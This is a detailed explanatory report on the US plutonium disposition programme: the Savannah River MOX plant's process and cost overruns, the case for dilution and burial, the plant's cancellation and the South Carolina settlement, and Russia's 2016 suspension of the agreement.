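1. Workers take apart the warhead's plutonium core, called a pit, and convert the metal into oxide powder.
2. Chemical equipment dissolves the powder in nitric acid and removes impurities such as gallium, americium and uranium. The plutonium then comes out of the solution as a solid, which operators heat to make clean oxide.
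3. Machines mill the clean oxide with depleted uranium oxide until plutonium makes up about 4% of the mixture.
4. Presses form the powder into pellets, furnaces sinter them (bake them until the grains fuse), and grinders trim them to size.
5. Automated lines load the pellets into metal rods, weld the rods shut, inspect them and bundle them into assemblies.

Purification and all later steps would take place in the MOX plant. The department had planned a separate plant for the pits, but cancelled it in January 2012. By then the department had spent $730 million on it, and the plant's expected cost had reached $4.5 billion to $4.8 billion, according to GAO's *Plutonium Disposition Program* (2014), an audit for Congress. The department moved the pit work to existing buildings at Savannah River and at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory in New Mexico. It also asked the contractor to add oxide-making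 equipment to the MOX plant, for another $262 million.

The auditors described a complex of nearly 56,000 square metres with about 300 process systems, 23,000 instruments and 137 km of process piping. Most of the work would happen inside about 340 gloveboxes, sealed cabinets that keep plutonium dust away from people. Machines would do nearly all the handling because plutonium gives off radiation.

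The contractor, MOX Services, a joint venture that included the French nuclear company Areva, based the design on two Areva plants. One, at La Hague, recovers plutonium from used fuel, and the other, Melox, makes MOX fuel. Both had run for years, so the technology was proven, but the American plant would receive plutonium of much more variable purity, some of it contaminated with chlorides.

Britain's Sellafield MOX Plant was designed to produce 120 tonnes of fuel a year but produced only 5. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Final Report of the Plutonium Disposition Red Team* (2015) attributed the shortfall to excessive automation, equipment that workers could not repair inside the gloveboxes, and too little storage between steps. The Red Team was a panel of 18 specialists that the laboratory's director, Thom Mason, assembled at the energy secretary's request. The panel thought the designers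 of the US plant had learned from Sellafield, but still expected trouble in getting so many automated systems to work together.

### Finding reactors for the fuel

Planners counted on seven ordinary American power reactors, each with MOX fuel in up to 40% of its core. Each MOX assembly contains 18.2 kg of plutonium, so a reactor that loaded 36 new ones every 18 months would take in about 435 kg of plutonium a year. Seven reactors would use about 3 tonnes a year, more than twice the agreement's minimum rate.

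By April 2014 no utility had signed a contract. The Plutonium Disposition Working Group (2014), a team that Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz had set up the year before, reported talks with the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility. The Energy Department had also negotiated terms for selling the fuel through Areva but had not signed them.

Utilities had little to gain from switching to MOX fuel. A uranium assembly cost about $1 million, and uranium prices were near historic lows. To use MOX, a utility would have to get a licence amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and spend about $20 million modifying each reactor. The new fuel would also perform slightly worse than the uranium fuel it replaced. Many utilities pass fuel costs on to their customers, so even free MOX would bring them risk and no profit.

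Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Red Team calculated that the fuel could replace at most $1.8 billion worth of uranium fuel over the life of the programme, and considered net income above $1 billion unrealistic. The department might have had to pay utilities to take the fuel, according to a study summarised in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Further increase in the cost of U.S. plutonium disposition program* (2014).

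There was also little operating experience. The Catawba power station in South Carolina began testing four assemblies containing American weapons plutonium in 2005. The Red Team attributed problems in the test to the design of the assemblies, not the plutonium pellets. Approving a new fuel normally takes about ten years, and the department suspended work on the approval in 2013.

American power stations, like Russia's, had no need of plutonium fuel, but the United States had no fast-reactor programme to turn to.

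### The estimates

Some estimates for the plant cover only construction, which includes designing, building and testing the factory. Lifetime estimates add the cost of running it, preparing the plutonium, treating the waste and getting the fuel into reactors. In the department's draft lifetime estimate of April 2013, construction of the MOX plant accounted for $7.4 billion of the $24.2 billion total. Running it would cost another $8.3 billion, and preparing plutonium, qualifying the fuel and arranging transport would cost $4.9 billion.

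The earliest figure for the MOX-only plan comes from the *Report to Congress* (2002) by the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that manages nuclear weapons and ran the disposition programme. The Army Corps of Engineers, which builds public works as well as military projects, later made independent construction estimates for the department.

In 2015 the Aerospace Corporation, a federally funded research centre, reviewed the working group's figures as an independent check ordered by Congress. That same year High Bridge Associates, a consultancy hired by the board of MOX Services, reviewed Aerospace's work.

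| Date | Estimate by | What it covers | MOX | Dilution and burial | Timetable for MOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2002 | National Nuclear Security Administration | Whole programme, in 2001 dollars | $3.8 billion | – | About 20 years |
| April 2007 | Energy Department | Construction | $4.8 billion | – | Opens September 2016 |
| September 2012 | MOX Services | Construction | $7.7 billion | – | Opens November 2019 |
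| April 2013 | NNSA (draft) | Whole programme, including past spending | $24.2 billion | – | Opens November 2019, runs about 15 years |
| 2013 | Army Corps of Engineers | Construction, at $500 million a year | $10.0 billion | – | Built by 2027 |
| 2013 | Army Corps of Engineers | Construction, at $350 million a year | $11.7 billion | – | Built by 2040 |
| April 2014 | Plutonium Disposition Working Group | Remaining programme | $25.1 billion | $8.8 billion | Finishes in 2043 |
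| April 2015 | Aerospace Corporation | Remaining programme, with construction at $500 million a year | $47.5 billion | $17.2 billion | 30 more years of construction |
| June 2015 | High Bridge Associates | Remaining programme, in 2014 dollars | $20.6 billion | $20.0 billion | – |
| August 2015 | Oak Ridge National Laboratory | Yearly cost of the programme, in 2015 dollars | $700–800 million | $400 million | Up to 18 years before operations begin |
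| 2016 | Army Corps of Engineers | Construction, at $350 million a year | $17.2 billion | – | Built by 2048 |
| 2018 | Energy Department | Remaining programme | $49.4 billion | $19.9 billion | – |

The working group dated the $4.8 billion baseline to 2008, but GAO dated it to April 2007. GAO explained that the department revised the baseline in December 2008, after a budget cut, to a cost of $4.9 billion and an opening date of October 2016.

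The working group's and Aerospace's totals include decades of expected inflation. In 2014 dollars, Aerospace's total of $47.5 billion comes to $27.2 billion, and its figure for dilution comes to $13.1 billion. The 2016 estimate of construction costs was about three and a half times the 2007 baseline, partly because the work was spread over 32 more years.

### Why the cost rose

When the department approved the $4.8 billion estimate, the design was about 58% complete. A review in July 2006 had already warned that the estimate relied on parts of the design that were less than half finished. As engineers completed the drawings, bids came in far above the contractor's assumptions. Critical components cost 60% more than expected on average, and one supplier bid four times what it had estimated three years earlier. The plant needed nearly a third more piping, and each foot took up to 26% more labour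 to install, so the total work on piping may have risen by about two-thirds. According to Power Magazine, NNSA waited until 2012 to tell its managers that a design should be 90% complete before they set its cost.

That rule might not have been enough. The department was also building a smaller facility next to the MOX plant to solidify the plant's liquid waste, and its design was about 90% complete when construction began. Its cost still rose from $344.5 million to $414.1 million, partly because the builders needed hundreds of design changes. That 20% overrun was much smaller than the MOX plant's 60% increase between 2007 and 2012, so starting with a nearly finished design probably helped.

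NNSA officials first told GAO that the immature design accounted for more than half of the MOX plant's overrun, then admitted they had no formal analysis to support this. Neither they nor GAO could say how much each cause had contributed.

**A French design under American rules.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to license the plant, and its requirements differed from those in France, especially on earthquakes. By July 2006, adapting the design had added $1.1 billion to the estimate. The department therefore knew about the problem before it set the baseline, but it still underestimated how many safety systems the commission would require. The contractor later told Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Red Team that the plant had about 15,000 items with a formal safety role, each requiring quality checks or monitoring. The panel thought that the contractor had interpreted the rules very cautiously,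 so the commission was not responsible for all of this cost.

**Scarce suppliers and staff.** American companies had built few nuclear facilities for more than 20 years, and few could still meet nuclear quality standards. MOX Services had to station its own inspectors at suppliers' factories. New nuclear projects in the region also hired away its staff, and in one year more than 15% of its engineers and technicians left for jobs in the industry that paid at least 25% more. The contractor blamed this "nuclear renaissance" for much of the overrun. NNSA replied that it had hired a company with experience of the market so that its estimates would allow for such risks.

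Under the contract, the government reimbursed all of the allowable costs of the contractor, MOX Services, and paid fees on top for good performance. By November 2013, NNSA had withheld $45.1 million in fees, almost a third of what MOX Services could have earned by then. That is a serious penalty for a company, but it was only about 1.5% of the nearly $3 billion overrun.

The fees also rewarded visible progress. NNSA paid $30.8 million for milestones such as finishing the roof and installing the first glovebox while the expected total cost was rising. Federal project staff said the contractor had made easy purchases early to make its progress look better. The Red Team agreed that the performance measures had encouraged the wrong behaviour. It also criticised the department for supervising so closely that MOX Services employed more than 200 people just to track costs and schedules.

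**Yearly budgets.** From 2013 the plant received much less money than its schedule required. The 2012 plan called for about $630 million in fiscal year 2015, and Congress provided $345 million. With a budget of $350 million a year, fixed costs such as security, management and maintenance would take about $250 million, leaving $100 million for construction. MOX Services estimated that cutting the yearly budget from $500 million to $350 million would add $1.2 billion to the cost and more than eight years to the schedule. The Army Corps put the extra cost at $1.7 billion and the delay at 13 years.

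The low budgets were also a result of the overrun. The department proposed slowing the work in 2013 because it doubted it could afford the plant. Some workers expected the project to be canceled and left, the project fell further behind, and its sponsors in Washington became less willing to fund it.

The Plutonium Disposition Working Group compared the MOX plant with three of the Energy Department's other first-of-a-kind nuclear projects, all of which had gone over budget, by between 24% and 117%. Any new plant for handling plutonium would probably have had some of these problems, but the department made them worse by committing to a price when little more than half of the design was ready.

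### The case for dilution and burial

Dilution and burial required much less construction than the MOX plant. The working group's plan called for two more gloveboxes at Savannah River, at a capital cost of $290 million, compared with $6.5 billion to finish the MOX plant. The repository in New Mexico had already accepted about 4.8 tonnes of diluted plutonium.

Both methods begin by taking pits apart and converting the metal to oxide. The MOX route then needed purification, fuel manufacture, licensing and reactors, while the dilution route needed only mixing, packing and transport. Most of the work of dilution was therefore also part of the MOX programme, which is the main reason to believe that dilution was cheaper.

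The working group thought dilution could begin in 2019 but would not end until 2046, three years after MOX. The limit was 380 grams of plutonium per container. If regulators allowed 1,000 grams, the job would take 15 years instead of 28.

Russia also had to accept the dilution method in writing, and it later cited the change of method as one of its grievances. Congress and New Mexico would have to approve changes at the repository, where existing and planned waste already accounted for most of the legal capacity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Red Team heard one calculation that 13 tonnes of diluted plutonium would fill 68% of the remaining space unless workers packed it more tightly or the state changed how it counted volume.

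### Were the rival estimates inflated?

MOX Services and its supporters argued that the department had exaggerated the cost of finishing the plant and underestimated the cost of replacing it. South Carolina's politicians, most prominently Senator Lindsey Graham, defended the plant in Congress on similar grounds. High Bridge made the case in detail. It halved Aerospace's $7.4 billion allowance for risk in the MOX programme and raised the allowance for dilution from $2.3 billion to $9.3 billion, which made the estimated costs of the two options almost equal.

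Part of the criticism was right. Aerospace had calculated that construction would take another 30 years at $500 million a year, or 86 years at about $350 million. The Red Team considered this unrealistic because it assumed that nobody would reorganise the work to fit a smaller budget. The contractor estimated that about $1.5 billion of construction work remained, which would take 15 years at $100 million of work a year. The Red Team also thought the operating costs were too high. Melox cost about $250 million a year to run, while the department expected the smaller American plant to cost more than $500 million.

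However, the $1.5 billion was the contractor's own figure, and nobody had verified it. The contractor, MOX Services, said the plant was about 65% complete. Federal staff on the site disputed this, possibly because most of the remaining work was the complicated part. According to MOX Services' 2015 progress figures, the concrete and other civil works were 93% finished, but it had installed only 27% of the gloveboxes and related equipment, 20% of the air ducts, 10% of the piping and 1% of the cable.

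High Bridge's calculations had problems too. It treated installing two gloveboxes in an existing building like building a major new nuclear plant. It also removed from the MOX estimate the risks of preparing plutonium, although both options needed that step. When the Red Team questioned them by telephone, High Bridge's analysts agreed that their final report should treat shared facilities the same way for both options.

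All these reviewers had some interest in the result. MOX Services' board paid High Bridge, and the Red Team worked for an energy secretary who was already looking for an alternative. But the Red Team compared an optimistic version of the MOX plan with a pessimistic version of dilution, and dilution was still much cheaper.

By the working group's figures, dilution was cheaper than the MOX programme even without the cost of finishing the plant, so inflated construction estimates cannot explain the gap. If somebody had finished the plant for free, operating it and running the rest of the programme would still have cost $18.7 billion, more than twice the full cost of dilution, $8.8 billion. Halving the operating costs as well would have left $13.5 billion.

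The critics had a stronger case that the department had underestimated the cost of dilution. According to GAO's *Case Study 8*, NNSA commissioned a new lifetime cost estimate for dilution in 2017 and completed it in March 2018. The new estimate was $19.9 billion, more than double the working group's figure. High Bridge had predicted nearly the same amount, although the two estimates probably used different price bases. But the estimate for MOX had also roughly doubled, so dilution was still the cheaper option, at about 40% of the cost of MOX.

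### The decision to stop

The Obama administration first expressed doubts in April 2013, warning in its budget request that MOX might be unaffordable. In March 2014, shortly before the working group published its report, the administration proposed putting the plant on cold standby, which meant halting construction while preserving the building. South Carolina sued, arguing that the department could not shut the project down with money Congress had provided for construction. The department agreed to keep building for the rest of that fiscal year, and the state dropped the case.

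Congress then neither ended the project nor funded it fully. It provided around $340 million a year for construction, less than half of the $700 million to $800 million that the Red Team thought the whole MOX programme needed. The Red Team had urged the department to decide quickly and secure steady funding, warning that delay was damaging the programme whichever method the department chose. In February 2016 the administration asked Congress to end the project, but Congress again funded more construction.

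As a compromise, a defence law for fiscal year 2018 allowed the energy secretary to stop construction if an alternative would cost less than about half as much as the remaining MOX programme. Energy Secretary Rick Perry told Congress in May 2018 that dilution met this condition. South Carolina sued again and won an order in June that kept construction going. An appeals court suspended the order on 9 October, and NNSA terminated the contract the next day, ending the project.

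Both World Nuclear News' *US Administration reaches settlement with South Carolina over plutonium removal* and Nuclear Engineering International date the end of the plant to 2018. Some accounts give 2016, when the administration first asked to terminate it, but construction continued for more than two years after that request. By 2018, the department had begun planning to use the building to make new weapon cores.

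The fuel plant had cost between $5 billion and $6 billion. GAO counted $3.4 billion by September 2012, Congress provided about $1.2 billion over the next three years, and another three years at the lower rate added roughly $1 billion. Including the cancelled pit plant and the waste building, the total was nearly $7 billion for three facilities that never processed any plutonium.

### The settlement with South Carolina

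South Carolina agreed in the early 2000s to receive plutonium because the MOX plant was supposed to turn it into fuel and send it away. To reassure the state, Congress passed a law in 2002 that set deadlines for removing the material if the plant failed to meet its production goals. If the Department of Energy missed those deadlines, it would owe the state $1 million a day from 2016, up to $100 million a year, until it met them. The department missed the first deadline, and the state sued for the money in 2016. Leone (2020), in *Energy Dept. to Pay $600M to Settle South Carolina Plutonium Lawsuit*, reported that the department was also going to miss the final deadline, in 2022.

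The two sides settled on 31 August 2020. The United States agreed to pay $600 million immediately and to remove the remaining 9.5 tonnes of plutonium by 2037 (South Carolina Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Wilson Announces Largest Single Legal Settlement in South Carolina History*, 2020). The payment was about twice the working group's estimate of the cost of the dilution equipment. It came from the Treasury's Judgment Fund, which pays legal claims against the government, so the Energy Department did not have to pay it from its own budget.

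In return, the state suspended the penalties until 1 January 2037. Alan Wilson, the state's attorney general, said the department was "buying 15 years of peace with South Carolina". If the department has removed none of the plutonium by 2037, it will owe $1.5 billion, according to One News Page's *Feds to pay South Carolina $600M in plutonium removal deal*.

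## 2014 to 2016: the dispute over dilution and Russia's suspension

By 2014 the Energy Department was looking for a way to bury its surplus plutonium instead of turning it into reactor fuel, but the plutonium agreement allowed a new method only with Russia's written consent, which Russia never gave. In April 2016 President Putin accused the United States of choosing a method that would let it put the plutonium back into weapons, and in October he suspended the agreement. His accusation raised the technical question of how easily the United States could reverse dilution and the legal question of whether it had already broken the agreement.

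### How dilution and burial work

Dilution starts with plutonium oxide, the same powder that the MOX plant would have used. At the Savannah River Site, workers open a can of oxide in a glovebox and blend in a dry material called the adulterant, nicknamed "stardust". The recipe is secret, but according to the National Academies, the department has disclosed that the adulterant has several components, could include commercially available materials, and is meant to dilute the Pu-239 and make it harder to recover.

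Each can of the mixture holds at most 150 grams of plutonium. Workers seal the can in a plastic bag, put the bagged can inside a second can, and load two of these packages into a steel pipe about 15 cm wide and 68 cm long. The pipe goes inside a 55-gallon drum, which keeps the plutonium in neighbouring pipes far enough apart to prevent a chain reaction. At 300 grams per drum, 34 tonnes of plutonium would fill about 113,000 drums.

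These dimensions give the pipe a volume of about 12 litres. If powder as dense as water filled half of it, plutonium would make up about 5% of the mixture by weight, close to the 4% in MOX fuel. By this rough estimate, the two methods dilute plutonium to a broadly similar degree.

At the New Mexico repository, crews stack the drums in rooms cut into rock salt. The salt flows slowly under pressure, closing the gaps and encasing the drums.

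NNSA exaggerated when it called this approach "already proven" in an October 2016 email, quoted in *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* (Reif, 2016). The department had told the National Academies that the repository already held 4.8 tonnes of similarly treated plutonium, but most of it turned out to be a different kind of waste. The reviewers could identify only 61 kg of diluted plutonium in the repository's records. A separate programme to dilute 6 tonnes at Savannah River had processed 52 kg by September 2019. Nearly every step had worked on its own, but nobody had run the whole sequence.

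### Why dilution leaves the plutonium weapons-grade

Under the agreement, plutonium counted as weapons-grade only if its ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 was no more than 0.10. A reactor raises this ratio by splitting some of the Pu-239 and turning some of the rest into Pu-240. Mixing in the adulterant doesn't change the ratio, because the adulterant contains no plutonium.

Blending in plutonium that is already rich in Pu-240 can raise the ratio without a reactor. Lyman and von Hippel proposed doing this with about 7 tonnes of Japanese-owned reactor-grade plutonium stranded in Britain, in *Dealing with Russia's Concerns about the Isotopics of Disposed Plutonium* (2016). The table applies their isotope figures to weapons plutonium that is 94% Pu-239 and 6% Pu-240, a typical mix.

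| Material | Pu-239 | Pu-240 | Ratio of Pu-240 to Pu-239 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons plutonium before dilution | 94% | 6% | 0.06 |
| The same plutonium after dilution with stardust | 94% | 6% | 0.06 |
| Reactor-grade plutonium | 56.6% | 23.2% | 0.41 |
| 34 t of weapons plutonium blended with 7 t of reactor-grade | 87.6% | 8.9% | 0.10 |

Seven tonnes would have pushed the mixture just over the limit. The Energy Department's Red Team had estimated that between 3 and 9 tonnes would be enough. Blending would have given the United States more plutonium to bury, but it would still have avoided the need to make fuel and find reactors to burn it. The blend would have met Russia's objection more formally than practically, because plutonium with 9% Pu-240 is almost as useful to an experienced weapons designer as plutonium with 6%. Seven tonnes would also have exceeded the agreement's 12% limit on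 blending, so Russia would have had to approve that too.

Russian specialists had always cared more about isotopes than the Americans did. A spokesman for Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, told the broadcaster RT in April 2016 that changing the isotopes was the only irreversible method and that "any chemical method is reversible". Podvig (2016), in *Can the US-Russia Plutonium Disposition Agreement Be Saved?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, wrote that Russian experts never really believed in the spent fuel standard. The 2010 text satisfied both governments because irradiation creates the radiation barrier the Americans wanted and also changes the isotopes, as the Russians wanted, whereas dilution does neither.

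Lyman and von Hippel thought the Russian position had little technical merit. Plutonium that has been through Russia's BN-800 fast reactor is no longer weapons-grade, but it can still be used in weapons. They cited a 1997 Energy Department assessment that advanced nuclear states could use reactor-grade plutonium to build weapons generally comparable to those made with weapons-grade material. Russia also planned to reprocess the used fuel eventually.

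Dolzikova (2016), also in the Bulletin, argued that Russia's method could even be the greater proliferation risk, because fast reactors can produce more plutonium than they consume. The 2010 limits on the BN-800 were meant to prevent it from doing so.

### How hard recovery would be

Diluted plutonium lacks the radiation and altered isotopic mix of used MOX fuel, so someone who got hold of the drums could extract it without remote-handling equipment. In its interim review, the National Academies committee concluded that dilution alone does not meet the spent fuel standard, and that the plutonium "remains recoverable by the United States" even after burial.

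In its final review in 2020, the committee reached the same conclusion. It added that, to keep the repository's federal certification, the department has to show that people could still remove the waste after closure. The department also had no plans for underground sensors after closing the site, so the committee thought that another state or a private group with enough mining expertise could take drums without anyone noticing. Drums of diluted plutonium would be worth taking because each holds 300 grams of Pu-239, compared with about 14 grams in an average drum of ordinary waste there.

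*U.S.-Russian Plutonium Disposition Deal Collapses Under Weight of MOX Battle* (Tabirian, 2016) quotes Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calling the claim that dilution was reversible "a lot of baloney". He expected the collapsing salt to make recovering the plutonium messy, and thought other countries would notice the work. The Energy Department also argued that recovery would take prohibitive effort and cost.

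Part of this disagreement comes from different assumptions about who would dig up the plutonium. A large American operation to reopen the mine would be hard to hide from satellites, but a small theft decades after closure might go unnoticed. At 4 kg of plutonium per weapon, a thief would need only 14 drums for one bomb, while a government that wanted a thousand more warheads would have to bring up more than 13,000 drums from 655 metres down and extract the plutonium from each.

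The United States would also have had little reason to mine the repository for plutonium, since it was keeping more than 38 tonnes in or available for weapons. Podvig found it hard to imagine anyone doing so while so much plutonium was available elsewhere. Putin was right that the United States could recover the plutonium, but recovering it would have added very little to the country's ability to build weapons.

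### Putin's complaint and the American reply

Putin raised the issue on 7 April 2016 at a media forum in St Petersburg, two months after the Obama administration had asked Congress to end the MOX project. According to the official transcript, quoted in the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Russia raises concerns about changes in U.S. plutonium disposition plan* (2016), Putin said that Russia had built the plants it promised and the United States had not. He said dilution would preserve "what is known as the breakout potential", meaning that the Americans could retrieve the plutonium and return it to weapons. He also gave the change of method as one reason Russia had not attended that spring's nuclear security summit in Washington, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2016).

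He made Russia's own record sound better than it was. Russia connected the BN-800 reactor to the grid in 2015, although the agreement's target for finishing it was 2012 to 2013. Still, Russia had a working reactor and fuel factory. Sergei Kiriyenko, then head of Rosatom, said the factory had taken two and a half years and a little over $200 million. The United States had spent several billion dollars on its own fuel factory, which was still years from completion.

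The State Department denied any violation. Its spokesman Eric Lund said the agreement let the two countries agree on methods other than irradiation, and acknowledged that this required written consent. He expected consultations to begin "at an appropriate later time", according to RFE/RL's *As Putin Swipes At U.S. Over Plutonium Disposal*. But Gary Samore, who had worked on arms control in the Clinton and Obama White Houses, told RFE/RL, "Putin is right. We're proposing to modify the agreement." Samore thought Russia would be within its rights to stop carrying out the agreement.

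Putin did not say he would reject an American request, and the panel expected Russia to use the issue for political pressure. But his speech made it harder for Russian officials to compromise. Matthew Bunn of Harvard told RFE/RL that he had believed an amendment was possible until Putin spoke.

American officials had not expected this to be such an obstacle. According to a legal case report, *Russia Suspends Bilateral Agreement with United States Disposal of Weapons-Grade Plutonium* (2017), the Red Team acknowledged in 2015 that Russia would have to accept dilution, in a decision "as much political as technical". It thought the United States had a reasonable negotiating position because it had let Russia switch to fast reactors in 2010. Outside specialists had been optimistic too. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Possible changes in U.S. and Russian excess plutonium disposition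 programs* (2014) summarised a study from early that year that predicted a change in the American method would have hardly any effect on Russian disposal.

There had been warnings in 2002. When the Energy Department dropped immobilisation, it explained that Russia would not accept that method alone because it left the isotopes unchanged. The department feared that if the United States relied only on immobilisation, Russia would lose interest in disposing of its own plutonium. Senator Pete Domenici of New Mexico, in a letter to the energy secretary about the repository, warned that diluting weapons material just to make disposal easier raised "serious questions" about whether the United States was following the controls it expected of other countries.

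### Whether the United States broke the agreement

By October 2016, Washington had arguably not yet broken the agreement. Article III governed how each country was to dispose of its plutonium, and the United States had not diluted any of the 34 tonnes. Congress was still paying for the MOX plant, and construction was continuing. The 2018 date for starting disposal had not arrived and was only a target. On this view, planning another method, spending $5 million on a concept for it and asking Congress to cancel the old one were preparations, and the United States would not have broken the agreement until the department disposed of covered plutonium without Russian consent.

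The opposing argument is that a country can break a treaty before its duties fall due by making clear that it will not perform them. The Vienna Convention, which sets out the general rules for treaties, treats repudiation of a treaty as a material breach. The administration had asked to abandon the only method the agreement allowed it to use. Dolzikova took roughly this view, calling the Russian accusation "technically premature" but "not inaccurate".

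The budget request fell short of a repudiation, however. The State Department kept saying that the agreement was binding and that it would ask for consent, and Congress refused to cancel the plant. Russian officials did not describe a completed breach either. In the October decree, Putin referred to the United States' "inability" to meet its obligations, and the notes to the accompanying bill described what the United States was attempting and planning. Mikhail Ulyanov, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, complained at the United Nations that Washington "has not officially notified Russia" of a new method. In a 2025 note quoted by Interfax, the Russian government still referred to an American "intention".

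Besides criticizing Washington's timing, Podvig wrote in his 2016 article that Putin had described the situation correctly but was wrong about American motives, which were financial. A State Department spokesperson had said that no renegotiation would be necessary. Podvig agreed only that the two countries would not have to start from scratch, and insisted that there was "no way around" asking Moscow for its written consent. He thought that, to an outsider, the United States seemed to be changing the terms partway through.

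He wanted the United States to make its case openly. It could invite the IAEA to monitor the whole process, including the secret adulterant and the repository, and place all 34 tonnes under the agency's safeguards. Some of the plutonium was still in classified weapon parts, but in an earlier joint project the United States, Russia and the agency had already done much of the technical work needed to inspect such parts. Even if Russia had still refused, it would have found it harder to abandon monitoring of its own plutonium.

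By 2025 he had become more critical, and on his website, Russian Forces (2025), he called the agreement one of the relatively rare cases in which the United States was at fault for violating an agreement, because it had decided not to wait for Russian approval. This criticism fits the events of 2018 better than those of 2016. In 2018 the Energy Department cancelled the MOX plant, which committed it to dilution without Russian consent. But Russia had already suspended the agreement, and a valid suspension normally releases both parties from their obligations. Up to October 2016 the United States could still have asked for consent and, if Russia refused, continued building the plant.

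Russia was partly responsible for the United States not asking sooner for its consent to dilution. Lyman told Tabirian that American officials had tried to explain dilution to the Russians, who did not want to negotiate until Congress had decided the fate of the MOX plant. Reif also reported that Moscow was waiting for Congress. Meanwhile, the plant's supporters in Congress argued that the United States had to keep building because Russia had not approved anything else. The lack of Russian consent therefore kept the plant going, which in turn gave Russia a reason not to discuss dilution.

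The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The End of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2016) blamed Moscow, stating that Russia had refused its approval before suspending the agreement. But no formal American request for that approval is publicly known.

### The decree and the law of October 2016

On 3 October 2016, Putin signed decree No. 511, which suspended the agreement and both its protocols. He gave three grounds: a "radical change of circumstances", a threat to strategic stability from unfriendly American actions, and American inability to dispose of the plutonium as agreed. The suspension would take effect 120 days after Washington received notice, so at the end of January 2017 at the earliest. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Decree by the President of the Russian Federation* (2016) contains an English translation.

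Neither the agreement nor its protocols had a withdrawal clause, and the panel's *Russia suspends implementation of plutonium disposition agreement* (2016) described the legal mechanism for suspension as unclear. Putin relied on a Russian law on treaties, and his government also claimed support from the Vienna Convention. The convention allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen, removes an essential basis for the state's consent, and radically transforms the duties it still has to perform. Sanctions and American troops in Eastern Europe did not make it harder for Russia to burn plutonium in its own reactor.

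The decree also contained a pledge that, unlike the agreement's ban on weapons use, covered all 34 tonnes of plutonium, including any still in storage, and ruled out any military purpose. The strength of the pledge depends partly on the translation. In the 2016 English version the plutonium "is not being used" for weapons, which describes the present, but Podvig translates the phrase as "shall not be used", which is a promise. His reading is reasonable because Russian legal texts often express duties in the present tense.

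A presidential decree is still weak protection, because a later decree can revoke it and no foreign inspector can check whether Russia is complying. The International Panel on Fissile Materials also found that the pledge does not appear in the law passed later that month to confirm the suspension.

Putin sent that law to parliament as a bill on the day he signed the decree. The lower house passed it on 19 October and the upper house approved it a week later, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency, and it came into force on 31 October. It set conditions for resuming the agreement, which TASS's *Russia may restart plutonium deal if US cancels Magnitsky Act* quotes from the draft:

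- The United States would have to cut its forces and military infrastructure in countries that joined NATO after 1 September 2000, back to the level on the day the agreement and its protocols entered into force.
- It would have to repeal the Magnitsky Act, a 2012 law against Russian officials linked to the death of the lawyer Sergei Magnitsky in a Moscow prison, along with the anti-Russian provisions of a 2014 law supporting Ukraine. It would also have to lift all its sanctions on Russia and pay for the damage, including losses from the counter-sanctions that Russia had imposed itself.
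- It would have to present a clear plan for disposing of its plutonium irreversibly.

Nine countries, including Estonia and Albania, had joined NATO since September 2000. The condition about troops is also hard to reconcile with the panel's argument that the agreement never entered into force. It tied American troop numbers to the date of entry into force, so the law's drafters evidently believed that the agreement had been in force.

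Russian officials presented the suspension as reversible. Ulyanov told the United Nations that "Russia does not walk out of the agreement", TASS reported, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would resume the agreement if Washington changed its policy. Josh Earnest, the White House press secretary, said the United States had been "steadfast since 2011" in carrying out its side of the agreement. That claim was hard to reconcile with the administration's attempt to cancel the plant. Another American official called the suspension "a big mistake", according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Says Russia's Suspension Of Weapons-Grade Plutonium Deal 'Big Mistake'* (2016).

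### Why Russia suspended the agreement

The general quarrel between the two governments explains the suspension better than the dispute over dilution does. Fishman and Litvinova (2016) observed in the Moscow Times that the stated reasons had little to do with plutonium disposal. The first two groups of Russia's conditions concern NATO, sanctions and money, and the United States could have met the third in full without satisfying Russia. Lavrov called the decision "a signal to Washington" that it could not impose sanctions and still cooperate wherever it pleased (TASS, *Lavrov assures Russian plutonium will remain beyond arms activity*).

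That week, Russia also suspended a 2013 agreement on nuclear research and terminated a 2010 agreement on converting Russian research reactors to safer fuel, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Developments in U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation*. Neither agreement concerned dilution, and the Foreign Ministry called these steps retaliation for sanctions over Ukraine.

Syria's role is less certain. Lyman called the suspension a "tit-for-tat" response to the breakdown of talks on the Syrian war. Putin suspended the agreement hours before the United States announced that it was leaving those talks, so he cannot have been responding to the announcement, though he may have expected it. Dolzikova pointed to a State Department spokesperson's remark a few days earlier that Russia would keep sending troops home "in body bags" if it did not stop bombing Aleppo. Neither the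 decree nor the conditions mention Syria, and a bill with such detailed demands probably took more than a few days to prepare. Records showing when officials began drafting the bill would help settle this, because a start in the spring would suggest the plutonium dispute or sanctions as the cause, while late September would suggest Syria.

Sanctions and Crimea alone do not explain why Russia waited until the autumn of 2016 to suspend the agreement, more than two years after the first sanctions. Dolzikova suggested that Putin wanted to damage Obama's record on nuclear security when Obama had too little time left in office to renegotiate. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, thought Russia wanted an excuse to extract concessions. If so, the demands were badly chosen, because no American government was likely to compensate Russia for its own trade bans. Podvig did not think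 Russia's leaders seriously expected the United States to meet the demands.

There is some evidence that Russia's grievance over dilution was real. Russia had objected to leaving the isotopes unchanged as early as 2002, long before it annexed Crimea. It had also built its own plants while the United States was trying to stop building its own. Podvig thought Russia cared little about the American plutonium itself but had reason to be concerned when the United States disregarded a binding obligation.

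However, Russia did not act like a government trying to get American plutonium into reactors. The Rosatom officials whose views Podvig described had serious reservations about dilution but would ultimately have accepted it. Blending in reactor-grade plutonium might have met the objection about isotopes, yet Russia is not known to have proposed it or any other compromise. A written Russian counter-offer from before October 2016 would be the best evidence that the disposal method was Russia's main concern.

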